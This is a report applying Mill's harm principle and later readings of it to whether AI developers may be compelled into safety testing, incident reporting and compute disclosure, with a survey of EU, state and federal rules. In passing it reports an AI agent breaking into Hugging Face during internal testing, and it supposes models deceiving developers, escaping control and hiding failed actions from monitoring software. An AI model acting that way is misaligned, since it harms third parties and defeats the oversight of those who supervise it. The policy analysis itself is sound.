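# Whether AI developers may be compelled to join shared safety testing, incident reporting and compute disclosure

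## What the three duties require and what has to be justified

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models above a legal size threshold. Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that place safety duties on these companies, and several bills in the US Congress would do the same nationally. This report covers three of those duties. Pre-deployment testing means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the developer releases it or uses it internally. Incident reporting means telling an authority, and sometimes other developers, about safety failures and near misses. Compute disclosure means telling an authority how much computing power a developer has used, or will use, to train a model. Together they make up a shared scheme, meaning common rules under which developers open part of their work so that others can learn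 from the results.

Some large developers favour rules of roughly this kind. OpenAI, for example, endorsed the Illinois law, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Compulsion is harder to justify when a developer refuses to join. The developer would lose staff time and some secrecy, if nothing else, so anyone who favours forcing it to join owes it a reason. The two main reasons in political philosophy are preventing harm to other people and fairness among those who benefit from a common effort. Whether either justifies compulsion depends a good deal on what exactly the developer would have to do.

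### Testing, reporting, disclosing

Testing usually starts with the developer's own staff. They check whether the model can do dangerous things, such as guide a novice through a step in making a pathogen, find and exploit a hole in a company's network, or hide something from the people who supervise it. Outside evaluators, who may work for a private firm or a government institute, then repeat or extend the tests. How much they find depends heavily on their access. An evaluator who can test the model without its refusals and read the developer's records learns more than one who sees only the finished product. Under current laws, the developer then decides whether to release the model, release it with more safeguards, or withhold it.

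The words "or puts it to use inside the company" matter because a model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began in an internal test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A rule that required testing only by the day of public release would have come too late for Hugging Face, a third party that had neither built nor bought the system that attacked it.

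Incident reporting begins when someone at the company notices that something has gone wrong. The company then has to judge whether the event meets the legal definition, and the reporting deadline runs from that point. Illinois counts four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident": unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or changes to them, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Much of the value of reporting depends on whether the authority that receives the report warns others, asks questions or does nothing.

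Compute disclosure takes the least work of the three duties. The developer calculates a model's training compute and reports the figure to an authority. The figure is a weak indicator of whether a model is dangerous, but the authority can use it to identify, before training has finished, which companies are training models big enough to need a closer look.

This is also how the duties support one another. Disclosing compute before a training run gives evaluators time to prepare. If an incident later contradicts their findings about what the model can and can't do, it reveals a gap in the tests, which evaluators can then close for every other developer's models as well. Without incident reports, evaluators would keep testing for last year's dangers, and they might never learn of a large training run if the company didn't have to disclose it.

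### Why the line runs at 10^26 or 10^25

A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. The usual measure of the computing power, or compute, that goes into training a model is the total number of these operations. One AI chip doing 10^15 operations a second without a pause would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion, operations. Ten thousand such chips would need just under four months.

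The 10^26 threshold appeals to legislators because developers know early whether they will reach it, since they plan the size of a training run before there is anything to test. Only rich companies can reach it, so it doesn't affect most universities and start-ups. Nobody thinks a model becomes dangerous at exactly that point. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the figure for some of its obligations, and California, New York and Illinois kept it. California and Illinois apply their heavier duties only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

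The EU set its threshold ten times lower and applies it more flexibly. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as carrying "systemic risk" unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

A fixed compute threshold covers more companies as training runs grow. Mondaq's briefing counts a handful of models above 10^26 operations today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let an official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so covering a small but dangerous model would take a new statute. The bill does close one obvious gap by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, along with the original training run. Another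 federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, instead covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices. That threshold becomes looser as computing gets cheaper, because a developer can train a bigger model without crossing it.

### Who must do what in December 2026

| Law | Whom it covers | Testing | Incident reporting | Compute disclosure | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumption above 10^25) | Developer must evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | Serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that a model will; compute figure in technical documentation | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
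| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Above 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Large developers assess catastrophic risk and publish summaries | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Published safety framework and transparency reports | 72 hours | None | From January 2027 |
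| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Large developers publish risk assessments; annual independent audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None | Signed July 2026; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

None of these laws requires a government test before a developer can release a model. In California, a developer can comply without having any outsider evaluate its model, as long as it publishes the extent to which outsiders were involved. Illinois is the first state to require an independent auditor, but the audit takes place once a year, regardless of what the company is releasing.

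The compute column is nearly empty because only the EU requires developers to disclose the figure. The three states use compute to determine which developers their laws cover but don't require those developers to report it, which is a little odd.

The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever it is based, which in practice means every major developer. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and the EU can fine one up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. "Compulsion" therefore mostly means fines, sometimes court orders, and prison only under the most extreme federal proposals.

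### The federal proposals

Congress has enacted no comprehensive AI law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The states were still acting without a federal framework in early December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

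The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and by mid-November it had eleven co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its duties grow with the size of the company. Any developer above 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a model. It must also report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the incident threatens life. The bill defines an incident more broadly than Illinois does and covers some near misses, since loss of control of a model counts whether or not it hurts anyone.

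A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, and register with the Under Secretary. It must submit a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The registration form covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. It doesn't cover training compute, although a company that registers discloses that it has passed 10^26 operations.

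For the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, the bill adds a licensed private "independent verification organization" that has access to unredacted records and staff and must report at least every six months. While the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, the verification organization judges whether that framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

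The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lapses after 45 days, a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding, breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations are crimes.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she released an outline that would keep stricter state laws and make the federal rules a minimum, but no full text had followed by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,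 2026), citing Politico, adds that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the new version.

A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, goes further on testing. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems, and developers could not deploy such systems without taking part. They could have to hand over material as sensitive as a model's code and weights, but the bill sets no pass mark for the evaluation. In September the two senators pressed for a vote, arguing in a letter that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

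Anthropic's draft would compel less than that. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private text that the company has shared with members of Congress. Covered developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Department of Commerce and accept regular review by registered outside evaluators. The government could block a model only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model. Like the original FRONTIER Act, the draft would override some state laws.

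Senators also held talks in September on a bill that would impose a general duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites a Reuters report. Any of these plans that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need a sponsor to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress while a Republican president keeps the veto, so Crowell & Moring call both the scope and the timing of any law uncertain.

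### A careful holdout

Suppose a company has trained a model with well over 10^26 operations. It has a good safety team, which tests every model before release and has twice held one back. The team keeps a log of near misses and learns from it. As far as is known, the company has never harmed anyone.

The developer refuses every part of the shared scheme. It bars outside evaluators from its models, keeps its incident log internal, and doesn't tell any authority how much compute it uses for training. It has plausible reasons: evaluators can leak information, government databases get hacked, and its safety team believes its own tests are better than the official ones. The team also reads every incident summary that other developers publish, and finds them useful.

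The company is invented, and a real one that behaved like this in California or the EU would already be breaking the law. The example is useful because the company isn't reckless. Almost everyone agrees that the state may step in against a reckless developer, but if the case for compulsion rests on recklessness, it doesn't apply to this company, and other developers lose the chance to learn from its near misses through the shared scheme.

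### Three questions about the holdout

People who argue about such a company tend to treat three questions as one. The first is whether the company ought to join, which concerns its own conduct and could arise even without regulators. Perhaps the holdout should share its log because others share theirs, or because giving a warning would be a small burden and might spare someone a disaster.

Whether a developer ought to join is a separate question from whether others may force it to. Grown children ought to keep in touch with their parents, but hardly anyone thinks the police should make them. The state may also enforce a duty that did not exist until a rule created it, such as the duty to drive on the right. So showing that a developer behaves badly by refusing to join would not be enough to justify a fine, and a fine could still be justified even if the developer had no prior duty to join.

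Whoever imposes these duties must also have the authority to do so. A customer who finds rats in a restaurant kitchen may be right that someone should close the place, but he can't close it himself. Much of the dispute in Washington is about who should have this authority. On the panel that Keith covered, a Utah legislator, the head of a technology trade group and a privacy advocate agreed that AI needs more oversight, but disagreed over whether Congress or the states should provide it and whether a federal law should displace state laws. Trahan's switch from a federal ceiling to a federal floor concerns the same issue, as does the clause in Anthropic's draft that bars every agency except Commerce from suspending a model.

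The distinction has some practical importance. A developer who complains that Illinois has no business regulating a company in San Francisco may have a good point about Illinois, but this is not an objection to mandatory incident reporting itself, because it would no longer apply if Congress passed the same rule. Similarly, OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois law is evidence that one developer is willing to join, but it doesn't give an unwilling developer any reason to accept that anyone may compel it to join.

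### The presumption of liberty

On the second question, most liberal political philosophy places the burden of justification on whoever wants to use force. It starts from a presumption of liberty, meaning that a person may do as he likes unless someone can show good reason to stop him. Joel Feinberg, the American philosopher of law, put it in roughly those terms at the start of *Harm to Others* (1984), where he held that coercion always needs a special justification. John Stuart Mill also placed the burden on those who would use force, and his test for meeting it was the prevention of harm to others.

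The presumption works somewhat like the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. Those who want to compel a holdout to join must make the case for it, and the holdout need not prove that its secrecy is wise. If the arguments for compelling it fail or are evenly balanced, it does not have to join.

The more compulsion would take away from developers, the stronger its justification must be. Handing a model's weights to a government laboratory is a much larger imposition than filing one number about a training run. An argument that justifies compulsory incident reporting may therefore not justify compulsory testing, so each duty needs its own defence.

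The presumption applies to companies, but less strongly than to people. People pursue their projects through companies, and a rule that binds a company binds the founders and engineers who work there. But Feinberg and Mill had human beings in mind, with lives to lead and consciences to offend. A corporation exists because the law lets it, and the law gives its shareholders limited liability, so perhaps the law may attach more conditions to it than to a person. A holdout forced to join stands to lose money, trade secrets and some control over its own work. These losses are real but less serious than losing the freedom to speak or worship, and a moderately strong argument should be enough to outweigh them.

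Another objection is that leaving the holdout alone isn't neutral. If its model can break into other people's networks, those people bear a risk they never agreed to, and their liberty counts too. This seems right, but it doesn't shift the burden of justification. The risk to others is one reason someone could give to meet that burden, and the strength of that reason depends on how large the risk is and how much joining the scheme would lower it.

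The federal proposals differ on whether and when the government must justify blocking a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can demand a quick hearing to challenge an emergency order, and the Secretary must justify the order there. Anthropic's draft requires Commerce to convince a judge before it can block a model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill keeps a model off the market until its developer has taken part in the evaluation programme, and no official has to show that anything is wrong with the model.

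The everyday duties differ again, because no authority has to prove anything about a particular company before its incident reports fall due. Legislators justify these duties once, for every developer above the threshold, and a good safety record does not exempt a company from them. That may be fair to most companies, but a careful company that refuses to take part can object that the justification never applied to companies like it.

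## Mill's harm principle and the refusal to cooperate

A careful developer that refuses to cooperate could base its objection on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that society may use power over a competent adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others". Philosophers call this the harm principle. Under it, other people may argue or plead with him, but they may not force him for his own good or because they believe a course of action would be wise or right.

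Several familiar arguments for joining the shared scheme fail this test. Outside evaluators might catch a flaw that would have embarrassed the holdout, and a good record with regulators might help it sell to hospitals, but these are benefits to the company itself. If decent companies share what they learn, that is a reason to think less of the holdout, but not to fine it. The principle also rules out a public campaign to punish the holdout on these grounds, because Mill applied it to "the moral coercion of public opinion" as well as to legal penalties.

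Mill held that society gains jurisdiction over conduct once it damages other people's interests. Anyone who wants to interfere must then also show that interfering would do more good than harm. This second question does not arise for conduct that affects nobody else. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* stresses that the weighing of costs and benefits starts after someone has shown that the action is harmful.

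Mill's principle clearly applies to people who attack or endanger others, but its wording is ambiguous about someone who merely declines to help. Mill first says that the purpose of compulsion must be to prevent harm, which would let society compel a harmless person if doing so protected somebody. A few lines later he adds that the conduct society wants to deter "must be calculated to produce evil to some one else", where "calculated" means roughly "likely", as it often did then. That seems to forbid compelling the harmless person.

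### The witness, the soldier and the rescuer

Mill complicated the question a page later by listing things that society may compel people to do for others. It may make a person testify in court and do his fair share of defending the country and of "any other joint work" that the society protecting him needs. It may also make him save a life or protect a defenceless person from mistreatment when that is obviously his duty.

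Mill's list of acts that people may be compelled to perform helps the case for compulsion. A developer that refuses to cooperate may hold a log of near misses that others need as evidence, the shared scheme looks like joint work, and a timely warning might save lives. But the list fits badly with the idea that only harmful conduct is open to interference. If a woman sees a stabbing from her window and would rather not spend a day in court, the court can still compel her to testify because her evidence is useful, even though she has harmed no one and poses no danger.

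Mill argued that people can cause evil by inaction as well as by action, and that they are accountable for the injury either way. He wanted much more caution about compulsion in cases of inaction. Holding someone accountable for doing evil was "the rule" and for not preventing it "the exception", though he thought many cases "clear enough and grave enough" to justify the exception. Even then, society might do better to hold back if the person was likely to act better when left to his own discretion, or if controlling him would produce greater evils than it prevented.

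The holdout's excuses fit those two reasons. Its safety team thinks its own tests are better than the official ones, and the company fears that hackers will get into a government database of incidents. These may be good arguments, but on Mill's account they concern the "special expediencies" of the case. A holdout that relies on them alone has granted that society has a say and is arguing about whether compulsion would work.

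In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill gives two conditions that society may enforce on everyone who lives in it, "at all costs" to those who refuse. People must not injure certain interests of others that ought to count as rights. They must also bear their share, "to be fixed on some equitable principle", of the labour and sacrifice of defending society and its members from injury. Mill lists the duty to bear a share separately from the duty not to injure, so he probably thought a person could shirk his share without injuring anyone.

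### Brown's reading and Lyons's

D. G. Brown's 1972 article *Mill on Liberty and Morality* opened the modern dispute. Brown saw that Mill's statement, taken literally, would let the state punish one person to frighten another, even if the person punished had put nobody at risk. He therefore proposed the harm-causation reading, under which society may interfere with a person's conduct only if that conduct is itself harmful to others.

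Ben Saunders, in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, formulates the view that a competent adult's conduct is liable to coercive interference if and only if it causes harm to others. He then amends this view in two ways on behalf of those who hold it. First, risk must count as well as actual injury, because Mill says so in several places. Second, since laws deal with kinds of conduct, the state may forbid a kind that tends to cause harm even though some instances of it are harmless. For example, the police may ticket a driver for speeding on an empty road at four in the morning, even though the driver may endanger nobody.

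Brown's reading accounts well for the freedom Mill cared about most. If what a man does affects nobody else, it can't harm anybody else, so the state must leave him alone, however much good redirecting him would do. The reading fits the case of the witness at her window less well.

David Lyons (1979), in *Liberty and Harm to Others*, started from Mill's applications of the principle because he thought they showed how to understand it. If Mill would compel witnesses, taxpayers and rescuers, the principle has to permit it. Lyons therefore proposed the harm-prevention reading, which in Saunders's formulation holds that conduct is liable to coercive interference if and only if interfering with it prevents harm to others. On this reading, the state may compel people who are not the source of the harm. Testimony helps courts restrain dangerous people, and compulsory contributions may be the only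 way to prevent starvation. Lyons thought the principle might even permit compulsory foreign aid, if the aid helped to prevent a war.

Brown's defenders can reply that Mill said inaction can cause harm, so perhaps the witness and the tax evader do harm people. Mark Tunick, who revived Brown's reading in 2024, makes this argument. When a witness's silence lets a dangerous man go free, the people he threatened suffer anxiety. A tax evader leaves his neighbours with higher tax bills.

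These descriptions feel contrived. Courts summon witnesses mainly to convict the right people, and countries don't raise armies to even out tax bills. It is also unclear what makes an omission a cause. Suppose a patient dies because she did not get her medicine. She would have lived if the nurse on duty had brought it, or if the man selling newspapers outside the hospital had. We say that the nurse caused the death because bringing the medicine was the nurse's job. Whether an omission causes harm therefore seems to depend on whether the person had a duty to act.

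Using the harm-causation reading against the holdout's silence is therefore circular. By keeping its incident log private, the holdout causes the accidents that a warning would have prevented only if it already had a duty to warn, and the harm principle was supposed to help establish that duty. A legislature could break the circle by creating the duty itself. But if every breach of a legal duty counts as a harm, legislators can turn anything into a harm by outlawing it, and the principle no longer restrains them. Tunick thinks that harming someone means violating a right, but also requires definite damage to avoid this problem. Saunders thinks that a violation of rights is enough for harm, but that people can also suffer harm without one.

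Saunders also reports a middle view from Samuel LaSelva, who wrote in 1988 that a person need only be "part of the sequence of events that results in harm" to be liable to interference. This view fits several of Mill's own examples better than Brown's reading does, at least in Tunick's strict version of Brown's reading. Mill wanted the law to punish buyers of stolen goods more severely because, as he wrote in an 1868 letter, there could be no professional thieves without them. He would also punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, even though the policeman does not commit the burglary himself. The bystander who comes across a drowning child is a harder case, because he is part of the sequence only if doing nothing counts as taking part, which brings back the problem of omissions.

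### Mill on compulsory testing

Mill once had to assess a law that forced people to undergo tests to protect others. Jeremy Waldron's *Mill on Liberty and on the Contagious Diseases Acts* (2007) recounts that the health of the roughly 270,000 members of the British armed forces was a public worry in the mid-nineteenth century, and that sexually transmitted disease was a large part of it. Parliament responded with a tentative Act in 1864, replaced it in 1866 and greatly extended the new Act in 1869, according to an article that a member read out in the Commons on 24 May 1870 (Hansard).

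Under the Contagious Diseases Acts, police in garrison and port towns could bring a woman they suspected of prostitution before a magistrate. She then faced regular medical examinations, and if a doctor found disease, a hospital could hold her until she recovered. A woman who refused examination risked prison, for up to six months as Mill understood it.

The case for the Acts was a lot like the case for testing frontier models. In both, the danger may be invisible until someone looks for it, and it threatens people who did not agree to it. For the Acts, those people were soldiers' wives and children. Mill nevertheless told a Royal Commission in May 1871 that the Acts were unjustifiable on principle, because they took away "the security of personal liberty". Someone who thinks the harm principle is about preventing harm would expect him to have some sympathy for the Acts, and Waldron found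 his position bewildering.

When the commissioners pressed him about the wives and children, Mill answered that a prostitute can infect only a man who seeks her out and knowingly takes the risk, and that the man then carries the disease home. He said the law should therefore act on the man, by making him pay heavy damages and giving his wife a right to divorce.

Tunick builds his case on this answer. In his version of the harm-causation reading, the state may coerce only the proximate cause of a harm, roughly a person whose conduct leads to it without anyone else's free and knowing choice in between. The client's choice comes between the prostitute's conduct and the harm to his wife, so the state may not coerce the prostitute. Tunick argues that this is why Mill opposed the Acts even though he knew they might reduce disease.

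Saunders replies from the same transcript. Mill said that if the law was going to examine anyone, it should apply the examination "to men as well as women, or if not to both, rather to men", and he said much the same later in the session. If Mill had thought the women immune because they were not proximate causes, he should have ruled out examining them on any terms. Tunick suggested to Saunders that "rather" may show Mill correcting himself mid-sentence, but this is less plausible because Mill repeated the point.

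Saunders gives more ordinary reasons for Mill's preference for pursuing the men. Mill thought the examination more degrading for women than for men. He also worried that official inspection would look like approval of prostitution, whereas a penalty on diseased soldiers would express disapproval. On the harm-prevention reading, such considerations apply once society has established that it may intervene and must decide whom to burden and how.

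On the whole, Saunders has the stronger argument, although the evidence is weak. Mill was answering hostile questions aloud, he told the commissioners that he had not studied the details of the Acts, and "if the women, then the men too" could be a point about equal treatment rather than a statement of what he would allow. Saunders doesn't overstate the importance of the testimony. It counts against the strict view that only proximate causes are liable, but it is consistent with LaSelva's view, because the prostitute is part of the causal chain.

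The shared scheme lacks much of what Mill disliked about the Acts. Evaluators examine a model and some records, which is far less intrusive than a forced examination of someone's body. Police had to guess which women were prostitutes, and Mill thought it safest to presume that officials will abuse any power that is easy to abuse. A compute threshold leaves officials much less room to guess. The scheme also covers every developer above the threshold, while the Acts required examinations of prostitutes but not their clients.

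Two of Mill's worries do apply to AI testing. A government that tests a model may seem to vouch for it. Mill also believed that laws of this kind drove prostitution underground, and a strict testing rule might similarly push a developer to train abroad. He did not object on grounds of liberty when a woman had freely agreed beforehand to examination and treatment. That exception would cover a developer that signed up for testing and later regretted it, but not one that never signed up.

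### What the state would have to show about the holdout

On Tunick's strict version of harm causation, the state could require tests for loss of control but not for help with weapons, although the same evaluators can look for both in the same model. If a terrorist uses the holdout's model to design a pathogen, his choice comes between the developer and the deaths, so the developer is not the proximate cause. In the Hugging Face breach, the agent broke in without any outside user having chosen the harm, so the state could require testing. On LaSelva's view, the developer is part of the causal chain in both cases, which seems much closer to how people ordinarily think about dangerous products.

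Every version of the harm-causation reading requires the state to identify something that a developer who refuses to cooperate does that endangers others. The best candidate is training and running very capable models. If that is dangerous even when done carefully, the state may attach conditions to it, just as it requires inspections of airlines that have never had a crash. How large the danger must be is a separate question.

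The holdout can say that its record shows no such danger. Legislators may answer that laws deal with kinds of conduct, and that training frontier models without outside checks is a kind that tends to cause harm. The holdout will prefer a narrower description of its conduct, such as training frontier models with a strong safety team that has twice held back a model. I doubt Mill can settle which description to use.

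 With so few frontier developers, there isn't much of a track record for either description.

The holdout can also insist that any condition reduce the danger that its own activity creates. Testing does that directly, and compute disclosure does it indirectly by showing an authority where to look. But much of the benefit of incident reporting goes to people threatened by other developers' models. Once the holdout has found and fixed a fault, telling an authority about it does not make its own model safer. So the harm-causation reading supports testing more readily than reporting, even though testing is the most intrusive of the three duties and reporting burdens the holdout far less.

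The harm-prevention reading covers incident reporting even when the holdout has been careful. Suppose its safety team discovers that a common training method leads models to hide failed actions from monitoring software, and repairs its own model. Another developer uses the same method without knowing about the fault, and a short report would let it make the repair before anyone gets hurt. For Lyons, that is enough to give society a say in whether the holdout reports. A careful company may even notice more near misses than a careless one, which would make its reports more useful.

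The state would still have to show that the report would prevent harm. If officials file reports without reading them, or take a year to pass on a warning, then forcing a developer to report prevents no harm and the justification fails. On this reading, a developer that refuses to report has a stronger argument if it challenges the regulator's competence than if it cites its own clean record.

Mill also thought that public opinion could justly punish someone who hurts others, or lacks consideration for their welfare, without violating anyone's rights, though the law could not. If a developer that withholds information is only being inconsiderate, newspapers and customers may punish it, but regulators may not.

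### Who else the state could conscript

Lyons's harm-prevention reading is too broad, because a great many people could prevent harm if forced to. A retired engineer may be better than anyone else at finding flaws in AI systems but prefer to stay retired. The holdout's head of safety might save more lives by working for a reckless rival. Drafting either of them would prevent harm, so on Lyons's reading society has jurisdiction over both. The same reasoning applies to a healthy man with a spare kidney, and it again raises Brown's worry about punishing a harmless person to deter others.

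Lyons's defenders can reply that having jurisdiction over conduct does not settle whether society should interfere with it. Drafted engineers do poor work, and everyone else would fear being drafted next, so leaving people alone will nearly always be better. That is probably true, but it makes the engineer's freedom depend on weighing the harms and benefits of interference, and Mill wanted to exempt much of life from that calculation. He said there was "no room for entertaining" the question of interference when a person's conduct affects nobody else. Growing tomatoes is conduct of that kind. If society could claim jurisdiction because the gardener could be doing something more useful, hardly any conduct would be private.

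Mill's list is narrower than Lyons's formula. He wrote of a fair share of necessary joint work, and of rescues that are obviously someone's duty. "Fair share" suggests a rule that requires something comparable from everyone in the same position, which rules out singling out one talented gardener. Courts do single out witnesses, but ask very little of them.

For AI developers, it seems natural to borrow from LaSelva and add the limit that the state may compel people to help against a danger only if they take part in the activity that creates it. The retired engineer no longer does, but the holdout trains the same kind of system as the companies whose accidents its reports might prevent, and its near misses come from its own work. Mill doesn't set this limit, since he would compel a rescuer who had nothing to do with the danger. Under it, the state could demand the incident log but couldn't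 force the safety team to work for it. The harm principle doesn't settle whether the holdout also owes the other developers a share in return for what it learns from their reports, which is a question of fairness.

It is also unclear whose safety counts. In *Harm to What Others?* (2024), Saunders distinguishes between a restrictive version of the principle, which lets a society defend only its own members, and a broader one, which lets it prevent harm to anyone. Mill sometimes relied on the restrictive version, yet he also supported laws against cruelty to animals and some humanitarian intervention abroad. If the restrictive version is right, Illinois may compel a Californian developer to report incidents to protect people in Illinois, but it can't count the lives that a report might save in Lagos. Its case would be weaker, but it would usually still have one, because people in Illinois use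 the same models as everyone else.

### Trade, and whether a company can claim Mill's protection

Mill designed the harm principle for individuals deciding how to live, and he treated trade differently. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* he calls trade "a social act". Anyone who sells goods to the public affects other people's interests, so society has jurisdiction over the selling. Mill still supported free trade but, as Saunders notes, he separated the case for it from the principle of liberty. He thought governments should mostly leave producers and sellers alone because buyers then get better and cheaper goods. That argument depends on results, so it fails where the results are bad. Mill thought controls on adulterated goods, or safety precautions for workers in dangerous jobs, hardly raised a question of personal liberty.

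In discussing the sale of poisons, Mill opposed making every buyer get a doctor's certificate, because that would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to obtain for honest purposes. But he would let the law require sellers to record their sales, to deter poisoners and help the police trace them afterwards. Nobody would first have to show that a particular shopkeeper had been careless. Mill was willing to put this burden on shopkeepers even though the poisoner is the proximate cause of the death.

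Compute disclosure is a similar kind of record, which takes little effort to keep and binds careful and careless companies alike. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would require evaluation before release, is closer to the doctor's certificate. A developer could fairly quote Mill against the bill, but only for his view that records usually achieve the same purpose with less burden.

The holdout gains little by arguing that it isn't trading while a model is still inside the company, because Mill treated production for sale the same way as sale. An agent that breaks into other people's networks also affects them whether or not anyone has bought it.

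It is less clear whether a company can claim the principle's protection at all. Mill wrote that his doctrine applied to "human beings in the maturity of their faculties", and he made the individual sovereign over "his own body and mind", neither of which a company has. He also defended the freedom of adults to unite for any purpose that doesn't harm others, provided that nobody has forced or deceived them. He did not say in that passage whether the body they form has a liberty of its own. The most natural view is that it has only the liberty of its members, "within the same limits". On that view, if a billionaire training models alone in his own data centre would have to report incidents, so would a company doing the same thing.

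A company perhaps has an even weaker claim to liberty under Mill's principle than its members do. Mill based his case for liberty on the interests of people as "progressive" beings, who develop by running their own lives. Requiring a large company to file an incident report doesn't hinder anyone's development in this sense. Its founders may believe that secrecy is safer, and they remain free to say so, publish their reasons and lobby against the law. The law restricts only how they run a business, and Mill would judge that restriction mainly by whether it does any good. Because he thought every restraint an evil in itself, a regulator would still have to meet this easier test by showing that the rule protects someone.

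If that is right, much of the disagreement between Brown and Lyons matters little when a company is fined, but it matters again when individuals are punished. The FRONTIER Act would make it a crime to wilfully defy a suspension order, and only individuals can be imprisoned. An engineer who faces prison is plainly one of the human beings Mill was writing about. On the harm-causation reading, a prosecutor would have to show that the engineer's own conduct had put other people in danger, regardless of what her employer had withheld.

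## When a risk to others is enough to justify compulsion

Most frontier models will probably never cause a catastrophe, and as far as anyone knows the careful holdout's models have never hurt anybody. If the state wants to compel the company to prevent harm, its justification has to be risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. But everybody who drives a car or lights a barbecue imposes some risk on others, and the state can't act on all of it.

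### Mill's "definite risk of damage"

In chapter four of *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that a case leaves "the province of liberty" whenever there is "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public. He contrasted this with "merely contingent" injury. A man who drinks at home every night may become less useful to society, but he breaks no specific duty to the public and hurts nobody in particular. Mill thought society could bear this kind of injury for the sake of freedom.

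Mill more likely used "definite" to mean specific than measured. He wrote of a definite risk just after remarking that a policeman deserves punishment for being drunk on duty. Mill had no idea how likely a burglary was during the policeman's shift, but he knew how the damage would come about. Someone would break into a house, and the officer would be too drunk to stop him. So the risk that a particular model will help someone make a pathogen may be definite in Mill's sense, even though nobody can say whether its probability is one in a hundred or one in a million.

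If a risk to others can justify compulsion, the state has to describe how a model could do damage and give some evidence that models of this kind can do it. A general worry that powerful technologies go wrong wouldn't be enough. The state can meet this standard for attacks on computer networks, since an OpenAI agent has already carried one out. For pathogens it has to rely more on test results and expert opinion. Mill's policeman, who may be punished for being drunk on duty, is an imperfect comparison, because he accepted a duty to stay sober when he took the job and a developer that refuses to join has accepted nothing. Still, the "contingent" injuries that Mill thought society should tolerate do no visible harm to any identifiable person, whereas a pandemic would hurt a great many people.

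Even a definite risk to others only entitles society to consider intervening, and does not by itself justify compulsion. A grocer who opens a shop opposite another may well ruin him, but Saunders notes in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* that Mill would not protect the loser, because competition is better for people in general. The state therefore needs a way to decide which risks to act on.

### Feinberg's rules for weighing a risk

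In *Harm to Others*, Joel Feinberg offered legislators rules for deciding when a risk to others justifies prohibiting conduct. The graver the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be, and a very probable harm needn't be very grave. The legislator should then weigh the risk against the value of the conduct, both to the person who engages in it and to everyone else. An ambulance driver and a teenager racing his friends may endanger pedestrians equally, but only the teenager should lose his licence. For extremely valuable conduct, Feinberg would accept risks up to the point of clear and present danger.

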